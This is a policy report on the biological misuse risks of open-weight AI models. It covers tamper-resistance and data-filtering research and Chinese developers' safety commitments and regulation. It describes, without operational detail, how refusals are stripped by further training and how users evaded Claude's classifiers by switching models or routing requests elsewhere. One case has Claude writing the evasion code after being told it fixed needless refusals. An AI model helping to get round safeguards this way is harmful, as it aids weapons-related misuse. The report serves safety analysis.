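CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's safeguards in place. Anyone who downloads the model can remove those safeguards without Z.ai or CAISI knowing.

A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards it was trained to have, and the developer can't repair them in every copy. When Mindgard told Moonshot that it had jailbroken Kimi K2.6, Moonshot could change the version it hosts but not the copies on other people's machines. It could also publish a corrected model, but someone who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

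### What a host can see

A developer that can't see how people use its model loses the chance to spot misuse and ban the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. All five involved people getting around the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the scientists' names and countries. It does not claim that any of them meant harm.

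CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* misreported one of Anthropic's caveats. It said Anthropic had described the cases as evidence of what its models can do, but that they could not show that anyone would use that ability to develop weapons. Anthropic wrote this about laboratory evaluations, and presented the cases as the real-world evidence that evaluations can't provide.

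In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to work at a military research institute, studying changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help both vaccine developers and weapons makers. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude while hiding their locations. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other affected AI companies.

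The operator was back within days. Within weeks, it had changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator had described the change as a fix for needless refusals.

Anthropic does not name the permissive models or say whether they were open-weight, so it is unclear whether any other host could have spotted the same pattern of use.

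In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning risky virus experiments with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The classifiers therefore reduced the help the researcher got, though they didn't stop the project. They would be less effective against someone willing to switch to GLM-5.2, which is probably a much better research assistant than Haiku 4.5.

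Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that the host will stop or even see risky work. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, and Anthropic's classifiers didn't block it. Two projects on toxins also went largely unblocked. Anthropic says this was by design, since its classifiers mainly aim to keep novices away from known weapons. Some of the reseller's traffic came through a service that retained no data, so Anthropic had little to examine afterwards.

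Nobody outside Anthropic can check these cases, and because Anthropic sells closed models, it gains when monitoring looks valuable. But the report includes several facts that embarrass the company, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help with the evasion code. Anthropic also avoids exaggerating the threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, found about 35 research efforts, and described most of them as ordinary civilian science.

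A host can see only part of a user's project. In a case from the same report's section on conventional weapons, a researcher in China with apparent military links used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a second model running on an internal network. Anthropic could read the conversations with Claude and ban the accounts, but it had no control over the second model. A biologist could divide a project in the same way, asking Claude the harmless questions and a private model the rest.

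### How easily refusals come off

Steph Guerra, whose team found safeguards cheap to remove, says in the RAND interview that "many capable actors" could obtain a highly capable model and strip out its refusals, but she doesn't say how much this would cost.

In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and other institutions tampered with 21 open-weight models and weakened the refusals of every one. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Mistral family, and none was a DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM model. Five were versions of one Llama model with extra defences. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* overstates the models' standing by calling them leading, since all 21 had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

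The team tried nine forms of tampering, each with many settings. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. For each form of tampering, the team kept the version with the most harmful answers, provided the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

This condition matters because tampering can also make a model much less capable. When the team maximised harmfulness without the condition, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may comply with every request but give few useful answers.

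Even with the condition, every model's worst score was above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without extra defences, the worst scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90, whether the developer was Chinese, American or French. Hossain and colleagues found no sign that refusals are easier to remove from Chinese models of this size, though Chinese models may refuse less on their developers' websites.

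The harmful requests covered many subjects, and the scoring did not check whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows that refusals are easy to remove, but it does not measure how much a tampered model would help with biology.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest models. In a smaller experiment, one form of tampering gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a score of 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion a score of 0.93, both higher than the scores of the 8-billion versions. Kimi K3 is far larger than either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that removing refusals from frontier-scale models may not work and can degrade them. It can still work well enough to be worrying, as it did when Anthropic tampered with GLM-5.3.

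Someone who wants a model without refusals may be able to download one instead of modifying a model themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for copies with their refusals removed, and Peter Garraghan of Mindgard says every open-weight model has such a version. Many of the 8,000 are probably duplicates, small models or damaged ones. But once one skilled person shares a good copy, others can use it without knowing how to remove refusals.

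Refusals can also weaken by accident. When Hossain and colleagues trained models further on harmless material, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests and lost little ability. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

### Training models to resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove, mostly by simulating attacks during safety training. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, then attacked the modified models. None of the defences reliably withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

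One defence, TAR, shows the trade-off between resisting tampering and keeping general ability. In a version of Llama that TAR's inventors released, it lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, that model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for ordinary Llama. Few people would choose to download a model that had lost so much ability.

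The defences did better against a much weaker attack. After the team tuned it, a method called Booster cut the harmfulness score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. This kind of protection might stop a casual user or prevent some accidental damage, but it won't stop someone who can run a stronger attack.

Safeguards tend to be less tamper-resistant in independent tests than their inventors claim. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of text. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent attackers broke the best defences within several hundred.

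Attacks may also become easier as AI improves. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, argues that the engineering skill needed to modify a model is a fragile barrier because AI companies are trying to automate it. An attacker could use one model to strip the safeguards from another. A defence would then mainly make the attack more expensive, and would have to make it much more expensive to deter a serious attacker. Guerra doubts that fully tamper-resistant safeguards will ever exist, and notes that people can also get round the safeguards on closed models.

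### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering pretraining data avoids part of this problem because the model learns less that could be misused. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this approach for biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in how much hazardous biology their training data contained.

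The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. It passed documents with fewer than two of the terms, which was more than 90% of them.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged hazardous. The team had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including ordinary biology, so that it would not reject every paper that mentioned a pathogen.

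The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, so computing requirements are a poor reason not to filter. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search caught, about 8% of the main training documents.

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure hazardous knowledge, it used the biology questions from WMDP, the quiz-like test that Ho and Berg had criticised. Another flaw in the test was that always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

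When the test didn't list answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects and in school and college biology. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of both comparisons because those subjects overlap with the hazardous material. The results therefore don't show how useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher, who would probably notice the missing knowledge most.

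The team then tried to put the knowledge back. It trained the models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still resisted, and they withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard for comparison was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. It failed in different places:

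| Test | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Further training on threat-related papers | Held best, up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| A passage with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training, then a passage in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The third row shows the main weakness of filtering, which is that filtered models can still use information given in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered many of them correctly when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but further training undid the protection.

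O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness may matter little, since a person who can find the right paper for a model can also read it. This is reasonable for facts, and their questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It is less reassuring for troubleshooting, where a beginner may have the paper and still not know what went wrong. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can do little more with a paper than repeat it, but a frontier model might combine several papers and apply them to a failed experiment. Filtering could therefore protect a large model less than it protected these small ones.

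Ten thousand training steps is also not many. The extra training text was less than a thousandth of what the models had originally read, and one run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who could manage a hundred steps could probably manage thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make and are fairly harmless. Truly hazardous data might be much harder to assemble, because doing so takes expertise the attacker presumably hopes to get from the model.

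Lee and colleagues reached similar conclusions about filtering training data in a smaller experiment, cited by O'Brien's team, with models of up to 500 million parameters. That is encouraging, but it was parallel work on even smaller models, not a replication at frontier scale. Two other groups filtered out toxic and generally harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Hazardous biology is mostly precise knowledge, so it may be one of the better uses for filtering. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so their poor results aren't evidence against filtering.

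Outsiders can't easily tell whether any Chinese developer filters out hazardous biology. The known filtering at Moonshot and Tencent concerns hacking, and DeepSeek's V4 report mentions none for hazardous science. American developers aren't much more open. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

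GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer all beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. This suggests that any filtering of hazardous biology from their training data left in enough to answer difficult questions about laboratory work with pathogens, or that the models learned enough later. A developer could provide much stronger evidence by training two small models, identical except that one is filtered, and publishing the difference, as Moonshot did for hacking with its two versions of Kimi.

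### Testing the model that people will use

A developer that keeps its model closed can reasonably test it with every safeguard running, because that is how people will use it. For an open-weight model, the same test covers only users who leave the safeguards in place. A useful assessment would also cover copies with refusals removed, copies given extra training in biology, and copies connected to search and laboratory software. Hossain and colleagues complain that developers often test only the original model.

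Paskov and colleagues similarly argue that developers and evaluators designed most current practices for closed models and miss the risks of publishing weights. That may explain why only one of the 37 open-weight families in their review met the first four approaches they propose. The review ended before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, so later releases could have improved the count.

With a failure rate that high, the problem can't be confined to a few developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, found that safety practices differ greatly between countries and developers. It also found no widely adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model, so developers who test badly break no common rule. A closed developer that skips a test can run it after release and add a safeguard, but an open-weight developer has to test before release for the result to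 protect anyone.

### Hardware as a barrier

The size of the best open-weight models keeps some people from misusing them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 20 of them just to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, probably to allow for speed and many simultaneous users, which a single attacker could do without. Training the model further usually takes more memory than running it.

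Most individuals can't afford to buy that equipment, but they can rent it. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $190 an hour. The cloud company would know who was paying, which might worry an attacker, but it wouldn't normally read the output of a customer's model. People can also pay a company that already hosts the model, though they would then be subject to that company's safeguards.

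Hardware costs mainly stop people with little money, since a well-funded group or a government can afford the machines. Guerra thinks model safeguards won't slow a sophisticated state programme either. Both barriers are therefore most useful against lone attackers with few resources. This is why RAND's proposed strategy also relies on barriers outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and being able to trace an attack to whoever carried it out.

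Smaller models also weaken the hardware barrier for lone attackers. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability and runs on modest equipment, but it may not keep the restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a model distilled from a DeepSeek model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs in China, while the DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of it. A biological refusal could disappear in the same way, and losing it would do more harm than losing political censorship.

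Anthropic says its own research shows that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the training conversations contain little biology, presumably because it learns to reason better. It also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic published no figures for this, and it made the claim while accusing several Chinese companies of copying Claude without permission. If Anthropic is right, filtering biology out of the training conversations would not be enough to keep a small model from becoming more useful to an attacker.

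A small model still loses some ability, and it is unclear how much of a large model's skill at troubleshooting experiments it keeps. There may be some time to find out. Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. But a copy saved today can become more useful without any change to its weights, as its owner gets cheaper hardware, better biological software to connect to it, and newer papers to put in the prompt.

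## What Chinese developers have promised and done

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do little about misuse, so the most important safety promises are about what the developer does before release. Chinese companies have signed two general pledges, and Shanghai AI Lab has helped write a more detailed system of risk levels that covers biology. Chinese developers have taken their strongest public measures against hacking. The nearest equivalent for biology is Tencent's statement about its own tests of Hy4, which outsiders can't yet check.

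### The two pledges

Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. MiniMax and another Chinese startup, 01.AI, joined later, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

Each signatory promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which those risks, if not reduced, would be intolerable. It promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. It also promised to publish a safety framework explaining its approach by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

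Under the commitments, each company decides which risks are severe and sets its own thresholds. The commitments don't single out biology or set separate rules for open-weight models. They include protecting unreleased weights from theft, but this helps little if the company is about to publish them.

Z.ai appears to have missed the Paris deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the research organisation METR, lists 12 developers that had published such policies, and none is Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report* also counted at least 12 such developers in November 2025. IBM, Mistral and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, are missing from METR's list too.

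In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic pledge called the AI Safety Commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and can't do. Much of the pledge resembles the Seoul text, but it omits the thresholds and the promise to hold back a dangerous model. It also covers safety management in general, so a company could keep it by testing for fraud, abuse and leaked personal data without testing for biological misuse.

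The safety tests run by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, are one way to check on the signatories. CAICT works with the alliance to recruit companies for the tests, according to the newsletter article *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests began in 2024 and originally covered harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. In February 2026, CAICT added a category for frontier risks that includes "misuse in dangerous domains", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Those domains presumably include biology, but CAICT added the category more than a year after the companies signed the pledge.

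### Yellow and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is closer to what the Seoul signatories promised. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines mark threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

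Evaluators assign a model to a zone based on where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it can do, so a biology score alone doesn't determine the zone. The same ability is less dangerous on a service that checks its users than in a model that anyone can download.

Shanghai AI Lab applied the system to 18 models in the technical report it published with the framework. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), nine were American, and one was from Mistral. For biology, the lab tested whether models could find mistakes in laboratory protocols, how much hazardous biology they knew, and whether they refused to share it.

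No model crossed a red line in any field. The lab gave the models the same overall rating on protocol mistakes as on hacking, where none had crossed the yellow line. It rated them one step worse on hazardous knowledge, the same as on persuasion, where most models were in the yellow zone. The lab concluded that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risk, and that a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling. This applied to both Chinese and foreign models.

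Anthropic had responded to similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 by turning on stronger protections. Shanghai AI Lab could not do the same, because other organisations had built the models and 13 of the 18 were already available to download.

Shanghai AI Lab updated the report in February 2026 with 13 newer models, including some from Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent. It revised five areas of risk but not biology, which it covered that year in its separate paper on biological jailbreaks.

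Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise while safeguards improve if models gain ability faster than protection, but Concordia had also just launched a new version of the platform, which may account for some of the rise.

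### Applying the zones to open weights

Version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, has a serious gap for open-weight models. In the yellow zone, it relies on user identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model, all of which a developer loses when it publishes the weights.

In November 2026, Concordia and Z.ai tried to fill the gap with the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They keep the yellow and red lines but argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing them at a lower level of ability. They recommend judging a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get from it after further training, not by how it behaves on release. They also consider how well a society could withstand an attack, for example whether DNA suppliers check their orders.

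| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even after someone modifies the model to remove its safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protections from both the developer and the sites that host the model | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer an API while deciding about the weights |
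| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspend or postpone release |

Tse and colleagues say developers should treat tampering with their own models, and measuring what the altered versions can do, as a necessary step before publishing weights. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a protected model and one stripped of its safeguards grows with the size of the model. If that holds for models as large as Kimi K3, tests run with the safeguards intact are least informative for the largest models, where the risk matters most.

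The thresholds are vague. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of ability, likely users, setting and resilience, but give no score at which an open-weight model should move from green to yellow. Two honest evaluators could therefore rate the same model differently, and a developer eager to publish a model could justify rating it green.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for releases well below the closed frontier, arguing that such models add little marginal risk. This could be a mistake in biology. The best closed models run behind classifiers, so an attacker may get less help from them than from a weaker model with no protection. A model eight months behind the frontier could therefore be the most useful one an attacker can get. Tse and colleagues recognise a related problem, that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one,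 and they suggest reviewing the thresholds periodically.

Three people from Z.ai contributed to the document, which makes Z.ai unusual among Chinese developers. But the document consists of recommendations, and it doesn't state Z.ai's own threshold for biology or place any GLM model in a zone. It therefore fulfills only part of what Zhipu promised in Seoul, and it came about 21 months after the deadline.

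### How little the developers publish

In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported on how often nine Chinese companies, including all five main developers discussed here, publish safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* summarises the review, which covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had results by launch.

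According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a figure or substantive finding on a named model. The result could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety did not count, and a result for a flagship model did not count for its smaller versions.

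That last rule makes the figure look worse than it is. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score 10%. The 857 models also include 116 research models, and many of the older or smaller releases were probably too weak to justify a biology test. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies, because the companies name and count versions differently.

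SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering all of hacking, biology and loss of control. A developer that had published only biology results would not meet this standard, so the finding does not rule out that some had. But it does mean that outsiders have had no full account of the dangers of any leading Chinese model.

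For 22 of the 31 models, the results came after launch, as they did for DeepSeek's R1, so outsiders could not consider them beforehand.

### More care over hacking than biology

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios reported. Z.ai also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights, according to Ding and Anderson, who surveyed recent Chinese releases in November 2026.

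*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits. A short delay can help protect against hacking, because an organisation that learns of a flaw can fix it before attackers get the model. It would help much less in biology, because nobody can develop a vaccine or persuade every DNA supplier to screen its orders in two weeks. A delay for biological safety would help only if the developer used it to improve the model's safeguards or was prepared to cancel the release.

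Moonshot and Tencent went further by reducing the models' own hacking ability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Tencent did something similar for Hy4. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, which keeps all of its safeguards under the company's control.

| Model | Measures against hacking | Reported measures for biology |
|---|---|---|
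| GLM-5.3 | Two-week delay, tests by security partners, warnings to affected organisations | None specific to biology |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber-related data left out of training | None specific to biology |
| Hy4 | Reduced hacking ability | Company tests, with a threshold it has not defined |
| Latest flagship Qwen | Reduced hacking ability, weights withheld | None specific to biology, though withholding the weights also prevents tampering |

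The technique Moonshot used would probably work for biology too. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of small models with little extra computation, and Tse and colleagues, including the three from Z.ai, call this one of the most durable defences for open weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not a perfect one. For biology, a company would also need specialists to decide what to remove, and would have to accept a model that knows less about some areas of medicine. Both seem manageable for Alibaba or Tencent.

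Chinese developers probably put hacking first because it is the more immediate problem. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, whereas no publicly known biological attack has used a Chinese model. Ding and Anderson also link the recent cuts in hacking ability to a government proposal to restrict exports of AI attack tools. If the proposal is the main reason, the companies may not do the same for biology until the government shows a similar interest in it.

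#### Tencent's claim about Hy4

Of these developers, only Tencent has said anything about biology. It reports that its tests put Hy4 below its threshold for high biological risk, but it has not defined that threshold. The claim could mean that the model is useless to an attacker, or only that it falls just below a very high threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several American developers founded, has published a standard that could help. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) focuses on guidance that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time an unskilled attacker would need to create a biological threat. The Forum says such guidance may not be enough without a laboratory and materials, so it treats the threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

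If Tencent uses a similar definition, it would need an uplift trial to establish its claim. Its promised safety report should describe who took part in any trial, how they performed compared with people who had only the internet, and whether Tencent also tested a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, doesn't seem to expect the reassurance to last. Ding and Anderson quote him as saying in November that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm. If he is right, Hy4's successor may be the first Tencent model for which the threshold affects the decision to release.

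### The developers' side

Chinese developers can reasonably argue that safety tests count even if they are unpublished. According to Arab48, DeepSeek states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models and has internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis accepts that companies may have tested privately. LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, argues that a lack of disclosure doesn't necessarily mean poor safety. It compares safety tests with smartphone benchmarks, which some manufacturers began tuning their phones to once good scores won applause at product launches.

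The comparison is partly valid, because a developer can train a model to refuse the questions on a well-known safety test without making it refuse much else. But testing on private questions, as CAISI does, addresses this problem better than reporting no results. LeiTech itself says that refusing to run a benchmark suggests a lack of confidence in the product.

Unpublished tests would also be less worrying if an independent Chinese body could confirm their results. China has a counterpart to the American and British institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. CAICT's tests could partly make up for this if they include biology and their results are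 specific enough to compare models.

The second defence is that Chinese models became dangerous later than American ones, so their developers had less reason to prepare. This was a fair point in early 2025, when even Amodei did not think DeepSeek's model was dangerous yet. It has been much weaker since about April 2026. By then, the best Chinese open-weight models had probably passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability.

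A young company might lack the resources to run a laboratory trial for every release, but written tests cost far less. Reflection AI ran four of them on 13 models, so Moonshot or Z.ai could presumably run them on one. Larger companies have even less excuse for skipping tests. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, one of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's review, had a new safety department.

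### How American developers compare

American companies have a better record of writing policies and publishing results. Nine of the 12 developers on METR's list are American. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major releases. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases the same way, so it is unclear how far the American figure would exceed 3.6%. It would still be well below 100%, since American companies also release many small models and versions.

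The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside reviewers assess Chinese and Western companies, found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. No Chinese company ranked in the top three. But the reviewers praised some practices that Chinese rules require, such as reporting incidents, and thought these gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures.

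American companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments". A Chinese company asked to adopt an American-style safety policy could reasonably question how long its American rivals intend to keep theirs. The same edition describes Z.ai as more transparent than other Chinese developers.

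For open-weight models, the most useful American precedent is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with other open and closed models. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available in open models but did not greatly advance it. Tse and colleagues now recommend this kind of worst-case test to Chinese developers.

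The test did not make gpt-oss's refusals strong, as the larger version's SPIKE-Bench results later showed. OpenAI had judged the model safe enough to release even if people removed its safeguards, so its refusals mattered less to the decision. Outsiders can dispute that judgment because OpenAI published its evidence. The developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have not published biological assessments that outsiders could examine in the same way.

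## Chinese state rules on releasing models

China does not appear to have a binding rule requiring developers to test a model for biological misuse before publishing its weights. Its binding rules on generative AI cover services for the Chinese public and deal mostly with political and social content. The government's clearest statements about AI and biological weapons are in guidance. The controls it proposed in October 2026 are mainly about hacking and China's technological lead.

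| Measure | Status | Does it reach published weights? | Does it name biological weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | Binding since August 2023 | Only indirectly | Not as a category of its own |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance, September 2025 | It describes the risk but offers little remedy | Yes |
| Export controls on AI technology | Draft, with compulsory registration since 16 October 2026 | Yes, above certain thresholds and with exemptions | Not among the harms the ministry cited |
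| Planning commission's safety standards | Announced 3 November 2026, no dates | Unclear | Not in reports of the announcement |

### Registration and its question sets

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

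TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, sets the details of the assessment. In early 2024 it issued a technical document that was formally provisional but widely followed. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the document was the only fairly detailed standard for these assessments, and regulators used it to judge services.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight come under violating "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the government and promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, other people's rights, and reliability in specialised fields such as medicine. Companies have to prepare three sets of questions:

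| Question set | Minimum size | What it must cover | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Subjects such as Chinese politics, history, culture and health | No more than 5% refused |

A company could meet these requirements without asking the model any questions about pathogens. It might include a few under terrorism, but if 20 of the 2,000 general questions were about biological weapons and the model answered all of them dangerously, its score would fall by only one percentage point. A pass mark of 90% is too low for instructions that could help someone cause an epidemic, though it may be reasonable for offensive remarks.

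The third set penalises over-refusal, which most of the biological tests described earlier don't measure.

TC260 has since made the document a national standard, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. CSET notes that the final version adds much more detail on matters such as keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. However, CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete hard and replace their models quickly.

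A companion standard on the data used for pretraining and later training took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. It would be a sensible place to require developers to filter out hazardous biology. In a draft that CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, safety includes protecting people from physical harm, which could cover weapons, but also preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Developers would therefore have some basis for reading "unsafe data" mainly as politically unsafe data.

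#### Developers that only publish weights

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company that only published weights would probably not have to register. However, the 2024 document instructed anyone building a public service on another developer's model to use a registered one, which gives such a company a reason to register if it wants Chinese business customers.

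The question matters less in practice because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent all run public chatbots in China. But these companies register a service, and they may be able to qualify partly because of filters on their own servers. A downloaded copy of the model doesn't include those filters.

### What the safety frameworks ask for

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that it isn't binding. They still take it seriously because the first edition led within four months to a draft plan for technical standards, some of which, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. The framework's acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei, among other companies.

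One of the nearly thirty risks TC260 lists is losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It warns that extremists and terrorists might acquire this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. TC260 calls for excluding sensitive data in these fields from training.

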